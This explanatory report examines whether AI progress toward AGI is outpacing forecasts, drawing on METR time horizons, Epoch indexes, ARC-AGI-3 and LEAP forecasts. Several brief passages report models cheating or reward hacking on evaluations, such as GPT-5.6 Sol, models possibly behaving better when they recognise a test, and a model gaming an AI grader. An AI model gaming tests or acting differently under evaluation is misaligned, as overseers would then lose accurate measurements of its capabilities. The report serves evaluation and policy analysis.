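# Is AGI Arriving Faster Than Expected, and Does That Make Testing of Frontier AI Urgent?

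## The argument that fast progress makes testing urgent

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a short essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, is probably a few years away. He also argued that the United States should set up a body to test the most capable AI models before companies release them. The heads of other leading AI companies made similar arguments in the same year. They all argue both that AI is advancing quickly and that testing cannot wait, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

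The essay followed an episode that Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the US government used an export-control order in June to freeze the strongest models of Anthropic, a rival company, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

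### What Hassabis wrote, and how others summarised it

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and says it is "probably only a few short years away". He describes a race among companies and among states, in which advances "are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He says that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree, and he treats that uncertainty as a reason for caution. He concludes from the rapid progress that frontier models need a new approach to testing, one that examiners can change as the models change.

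Nicole Kobie wrote in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* that Hassabis based his call on progress that was "faster than expected" and AGI that would arrive "imminently". Neither phrase is in his essay. Hassabis does mention "the field's acceleration", but he compares the pace of progress with researchers' understanding of the systems they build, not with what he or anyone else had forecast. Progress could match every forecast and still outpace that understanding. "Imminently" also drops his "probably" and makes a few years sound like months.

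The "faster than expected" wording predates the essay. It appeared in May in longform.social's *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026), which summarized an interview Hassabis had given to Axios. The interview itself, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), contains no such statement. Hassabis told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible, so his date had moved by a year at most.

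His other remarks are mixed on whether AGI is arriving faster than expected. In a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that several things he had thought "a bit further out" had already arrived. He also said that the only real scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, coped with language. On the 20VC podcast, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he recalled that his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and judged the field "pretty much on track". He added that the gains from making models larger were somewhat smaller than they used to be. By his account, then, some advances came early but the expected date of AGI hardly changed. He also admitted to Axios that he had chosen some provocative terms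 to create urgency, which is a good reason to look for measurements rather than rely on his phrasing.

If forecasters have underestimated AI progress for years, their current forecasts may also be too low, and governments that plan by them could act too late.

### Who else made the argument

OpenAI made this argument six weeks before Hassabis, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). The company said that AI systems were beginning to show worrying abilities in cyberattack, biological misuse and autonomy. It also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI speeding up the development of AI. On these grounds it asked for a federal framework. Eight days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He contrasted the speed of AI with that of the US Congress, which can take several years to act, and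 called for mandatory third-party testing, with a government power to block a release.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him on pacing. By the start of December, Amodei had written a sequel. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, its principles for legislation include testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

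This agreement among company leaders is good evidence that people inside the companies take the argument seriously, but weaker evidence that its premises are true. In a reply to Hassabis, collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the policy writer Samuel Hammond found it striking that leaders at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were raising the alarm "all fairly independently". But Axios reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the other company heads before he published. The leaders also talk to one another, see similar unreleased models, and sell the technology whose power they describe.

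### What the terms mean

People in this debate define AGI differently. Hassabis's standard is the whole range of human cognition, and he told the 20VC podcast that today's systems still lack continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and consistency. Amodei writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, in its commentary on an earlier essay of his, lists five properties of such a system: it is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts on its own over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* defines AGI as AI that could fully automate AI research and development.

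These milestones could fall in different years. A system that did all AI research without human help would meet the research definition, but it could still fail Hassabis's if it lacked some ability that AI research doesn't require. Amodei's standard covers most domains, while Hassabis's covers all of them, but Amodei's sets a higher bar within the domains it covers. The research milestone is the critical one for anyone worried about pace. The presenter at Anthropic thought that software progress might then become, for example, ten times faster, but acknowledged that diminishing returns or the cost of experiments could prevent this.

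A loose definition also makes a forecast hard to check. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would count as the prediction coming true before concluding that it probably would not.

Four other terms recur throughout the debate:

- A **timeline** is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will exist, given as a date or as a spread of probabilities over dates. Hassabis's timeline for AGI, as he gave it at Stanford, is 2030 plus or minus a year.
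- A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Where the line falls is a matter of choice. Hassabis would draw it by scores on a set of benchmarks (standardised tests), Amodei by the amount of computing power.
- **Pre-deployment testing** means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it.
- **Internal deployment** is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, before release or without any release at all.

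The last two are in some tension. In one of the replies that Mowshowitz gathered, Eli Tyre asks whether a company escapes the testing altogether if it never releases a frontier model and uses it only to build stronger ones. Tests run 30 days before release come too late for whatever the model did in the months when only its developer had it.

### High, accelerating, or ahead of forecast

People who say that AI is moving fast may mean that capability is high, that it is rising faster than before, or that it is rising faster than people forecast. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

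An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose that AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months, so that after *t* months it is 2^(t/6) hours. Suppose also that forecasters had expected it to double every twelve months, which gives 2^(t/12) hours.

| Time elapsed | Actual task length | Forecast task length |
|---|---|---|
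| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 8 hours |

Forecasters can fall further behind every month without progress speeding up. This happens if the doubling time stays at six months but they assumed a longer one from the start. Progress can also accelerate as predicted, in which case it is not faster than expected. Capability can stay dangerously high long after progress has stalled.

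Steady exponential progress can also be mistaken for acceleration. In the example, the first half-year adds one hour and the fourth adds eight, so the curve steepens on an ordinary chart even though the doubling time stays the same. Exponential progress has accelerated only if the doubling time has become shorter. Many benchmarks cannot show this, because scores flatten as they near 100 per cent, however fast the models are improving.

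The leaders' texts look less alike when sorted this way. OpenAI's blueprint is mostly about the level of capability, though it includes recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of acceleration. In June, Amodei described an exponential that Anthropic "could see clearly", while policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time took it for a more ordinary technology. His account implies that other people were surprised, but not that progress accelerated. His September essay does claim acceleration, but over a few months, which is a short period for establishing a change in trend.

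High capability is a reason to deal with hazards that exist today, while acceleration leaves less time before the next ones and makes tests go out of date sooner. If forecasts have repeatedly underestimated progress, planners should allow for wider error, especially the possibility that capabilities will arrive earlier than predicted.

### The argument step by step

Put together from these texts, the case for urgent testing runs as follows.

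1. Progress in AI has beaten expectations.
2. AGI is probably near.
3. The dangers of AI grow with its capability.
4. Testing reduces those dangers.
5. A testing regime takes time to build.
6. Therefore governments and companies should start building one now.

**Progress has beaten expectations.** This premise can be settled only by comparing results with predictions written down beforehand, with numbers and dates, on the same measure. Memory is a poor substitute because the people who were surprised are the ones who bring it up. If people who follow the field closely were about right, the premise becomes a claim about only the public and its legislators. That would still matter, since legislators act on their own expectations.

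**AGI is probably near.** Trends on tasks that resemble real work, extended to a stated definition of AGI, would support this premise. So would forecasters with good records settling on early dates. The premise is weaker as long as models lack the abilities Hassabis lists as missing. Models that excel in tests but stumble in ordinary use also count against it. Hassabis calls today's systems "jagged" because they can fail elementary questions when someone rewords them.

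**The dangers grow with capability.** Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He expects that biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. Higher scores from each generation of models on the same test of a dangerous skill would support this premise, as would real incidents of growing severity. The premise would weaken if defenders gained as much from new models as attackers, or if safeguards improved faster than the hazards. The danger also depends on who has access. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, along with graver biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. Counting from July 2026, that means by January 2028, a year or more before his earliest date for AGI.

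**Testing reduces the dangers.** This is true only if someone acts on the results by fixing the model, restricting it or holding it back. Cases where testers found a flaw and the developer fixed it would support the premise. Evidence that testers missed dangers that later came to light, or that models recognised a test and behaved better during it, would weaken it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once a test finds a model dangerous.

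**A testing regime takes time to build.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, lists the missing pieces as methods of measurement, definitions of the thresholds, and institutions to carry out the assessments. Hassabis wants his proposed testing body at work "before year-end". Both views can be right if opening an office takes months and learning to test well takes years, but a government that cites a long lead time as its reason to hurry should say which of these it means. The evidence would be how long existing testing bodies, in AI and in other industries, took to start work and then to become competent.

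The lead time for a testing regime is the time from the decision to create it until it works, and work has to begin at least that long before the danger arrives. If AGI comes in 2030 and the lead time is three years, a government that starts in mid-2026 finishes in mid-2029, within Hassabis's margin of error for the arrival of AGI. If the lead time is six months, the government has about three years to spare and could reasonably wait for better tests. The lead time therefore matters as much as the date of AGI, though the company leaders say far less about it. According to Amodei, the danger of cyberattack has already arrived, so the urgency of testing for it doesn't depend on when AGI comes.

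Both men acknowledge that starting early risks getting the rules wrong. Amodei explains that Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and a law written then might have missed the real ones. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AI regulation from two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by now. The case for starting now therefore also depends on examiners being able to revise today's tests quickly enough to suit the models of 2029. Hassabis suggests revising them every quarter, at least at first.

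## Measured trends in AI capability

To find out whether AI capability is doubling faster than before, researchers need one scale that covers several generations of models. Most benchmarks soon saturate, meaning that models get nearly full marks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the harder benchmarks that replace them use different scales. Models can also get high marks without being useful in practice. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

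METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts. This measure puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs. Forecasters rely heavily on the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

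### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, sets out the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks with a result that software can check. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.
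3. The model attempts each task six times, working through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR's staff then look for reward hacking, meaning runs in which the model got the points without doing the task.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80.

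The curve can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with *h* = 16 hours and *k* = 1, it gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

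The invented figures are close to the real ones for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80 per cent horizon as four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that when models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A long task, in METR's sense, is a job such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

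### How fast the horizon has doubled

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 320 minutes. The doubling time depends on where the series starts. The table shows confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them, and its last column is based on the larger task set.

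| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so a one-hour horizon grows to about seven hours in a year. At the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time in that period, it grows to about five hours or about eleven. The new tasks hardly change the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

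Some of the apparent acceleration in the lower rows, where doubling times are shorter, comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It gives no interval for the shortest doubling time, 89 days.

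The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4's time horizon was at the start of this easier range, and models over the next two years advanced through it, which would have made their progress look faster than it was.

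However, the horizon has kept growing quickly after that period. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, the doubling time would be about 130 days. This is only a rough check because it uses two models with wide intervals, but the result is still well below 197 days.

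Errors in the human task times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the doubling time.

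### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate the 50 per cent point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

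Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between about 11 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The top of the range is about 25 times the bottom, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that equals about a year and a half of progress.

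On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence that growth continued after the older tasks ran out, but it doesn't show that growth has sped up again. The full title of METR's post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

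### Capability indexes and Epoch AI's study

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from school testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a mathematics index. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function. A model has a 50 per cent chance when its ability equals the difficulty and, if *a* = 1, an 88 per cent chance when its ability is two units higher. A computer searches for the values of θ, *a* and *b* that best fit all the recorded answers.

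Unlike a single benchmark, the scale can add new, harder questions as old ones saturate, provided that some models have attempted both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make it comparable with its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

In April 2026 Epoch tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line through gently bending curves to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve will always fit past data well, Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results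 up to a certain date, measured its errors on later ones, then added another result and repeated the process. The main test was the error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for instance to prevent more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, best predicted those three measures. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch cannot isolate the cause, because within the same few months companies also let models compute for longer on each answer and used more reinforcement learning, a form of training that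 rewards success.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models for those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The pair of lines implies that progress sped up once, whereas a hyperbola implies that it keeps getting faster. Epoch's later figures for the ECI fit a single change better. Using data to December 2025, Epoch estimated a gain of about 15 points a year after April 2024. In September 2026, it estimated 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, which was 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier.

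The index is also consistent with METR's chart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so a gain of 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. Anthropic may be an exception to the steady pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though Naam attributes much of Anthropic's speed to catching up with rivals.

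All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Progress has also been rapid in cybersecurity, where Amodei sees the danger as already present. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that new models were ahead of the earlier trend on its own cyber tasks. It put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. But an attack either works or fails, so cyber tasks are also easy to check, and progress on them is weak evidence of progress in work that calls for judgement.

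### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI, and people can solve all of it. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

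On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation had run the model with two harnesses (a harness is the software that shows a model the puzzle and passes on its moves). The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the gap of about 32 points between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness.

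The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing models over time, and a rise of that size in under six months is still extraordinary. The higher score may better reflect what people could do with the model, because users can build their own harnesses. A safety examiner who tests a model with a plain harness could therefore badly underestimate it. The benchmark also had little room left for higher scores within half a year of its release, so tracking the trend into 2027 will require another benchmark.

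### Success half the time is not reliability

Many real tasks need more than 50 per cent reliability, partly because errors compound when one task depends on another. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* turns to the 80 per cent horizon for this reason. Even with an 80 per cent chance of success at each step, five steps in a row all succeed only about a third of the time.

METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher levels. It has not measured a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few faulty ones. Requiring higher reliability therefore shortens the measured horizon but probably has much less effect on how fast it grows.

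A 50 per cent average also hides differences in reliability between tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those, but people often don't know this when the work is new.

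People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures a model's horizon as the longest task at which it is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 per cent horizon over the same period. The comparison with people is fairer than a fixed threshold, but the result is fragile. Success rates fall with task length for both people and models, and where the two curves are close together, a small error in either one greatly changes the task length at which they cross.

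### Tidy tasks and real work

METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unlike ordinary work. The people it times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the code would be quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

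Figures from inside the companies also show that models are much less capable at real work than on METR's tasks. Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Models are improving at work as well, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

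METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, and the value of a new research direction may not be clear for months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

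Users have noticed something similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reviews GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that did so well on ARC-AGI-3. He wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative too.

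The best evidence on the other side is METR's study of other fields, which found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, models in their weaker fields are some years behind where they are in programming but improving at the same rate. Two weak results on judgement tasks from a single date can't show whether that is true, so METR would have to repeat the tests with later models.

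### Where AGI lies on the scale

Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not give a date for AGI unless a specific level on the scale were defined as AGI. Second Thoughts made this point about METR's first chart in 2025, when many readers took it as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. The article argued that the chart provided little information about AGI beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The shorter doubling times published since then have weakened that evidence.

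Gregory Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same increase in heat. A small step in a score may therefore be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. Lewis concludes that a curve on a chart of these scores cannot establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" or has stopped improving. His argument doesn't apply to narrower claims, such as that models now complete programming tasks that they failed a year ago.

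Projected arrival dates depend heavily on the choice of target. From a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, a working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7. At METR's doubling times of 89 and 197 days, models would reach the month-long horizon after 10 to 22 months and the year-long horizon after about 20 to 45. If models do worse on real work by the factor of 33 that Naam calculates from OpenAI's data, each target would take another five doublings, or 15 to 33 months.

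Nobody has shown that completing tasks of either length amounts to AGI. Hassabis counts continuous learning among the abilities today's systems lack. METR's tasks are self-contained by design, so a model could do well on very long ones without learning anything from one task to the next.

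## Past forecasts checked against what happened

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd founded the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. By his scoring, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd estimates that the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

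Todd started with his own article and five questions he had answered as a member of a forecasting panel, then added some well-known forecasts by other people, rather than drawing a sample. His list therefore leans towards questions that interest someone who already took early AGI seriously. He judges that about three of the article's figures were on track and three or four were too slow. On three of the five panel questions, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and his forecasts for the other two were much too low.

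### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Todd's five questions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, whom the institute surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. For quantities such as benchmark scores, panelists give a median, which is the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and often a range around it.

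In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

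The experts' forecast converts into months as follows:

1. There are 255 days from 20 April to 31 December. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings, so the experts expected one doubling about every 216 days.
2. Growth from 1.5 to 3.1 hours is log₂(3.1/1.5) = 1.05 doublings. At the expected rate that takes about 226 days, until 2 December.
3. METR published the result on 8 May, 208 days before 2 December. It came almost seven months early.

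Some of those seven months reflect an outdated starting figure rather than fast progress. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so the 1.5-hour figure was probably out of date when the panelists saw it. Naam puts the same model at four hours, which would already have exceeded all three groups' end-of-year forecasts.

The institute also asked when a model would reach a horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. At the rate implied by the experts' forecast for 2026, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight hours by September 2027, so by answering 2030 they assumed that progress would slow considerably. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on both questions, which is the reverse of Todd's ranking.

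### Five years early, or five problems

The panel's biggest misses were on hard benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was about five years ahead of the panel's 2030 forecast and one year ahead of its 2026 forecast. A miss measured this way tends to look larger the further ahead the forecast was.

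The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so 14 per cent is about two problems and 33 per cent is five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, two fewer than GPT-5.2. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53 per cent, which would be eight problems. The experts were clearly too low on either figure, but with such a small set, a few problems change the size of their error.

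FrontierMath is a larger set of research-level mathematics problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI score in 2030 would be 75 per cent, and the median member of the public predicted 50 per cent. Only 23 per cent of experts expected a score of at least 90 per cent. According to Todd, the best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of the experts' forecast.

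That comparison is also flawed, because the test changed after the panelists made their forecasts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A model could lose points for a right answer on the uncorrected set, so part of the later rise in scores may come from the corrections. The corrections can't explain a three-year lead, though, because the score had already reached 40 per cent before the update.

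In mathematics, AI also surprised forecasters outside benchmarks. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. If the proof holds, it came about 28 years before the survey's median date. LEAP's experts were closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave only a 7 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

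### Forecasters who came closer

Other forecasters did much better over the same period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict what AI would do by the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as fairly junior people with experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

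| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
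| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

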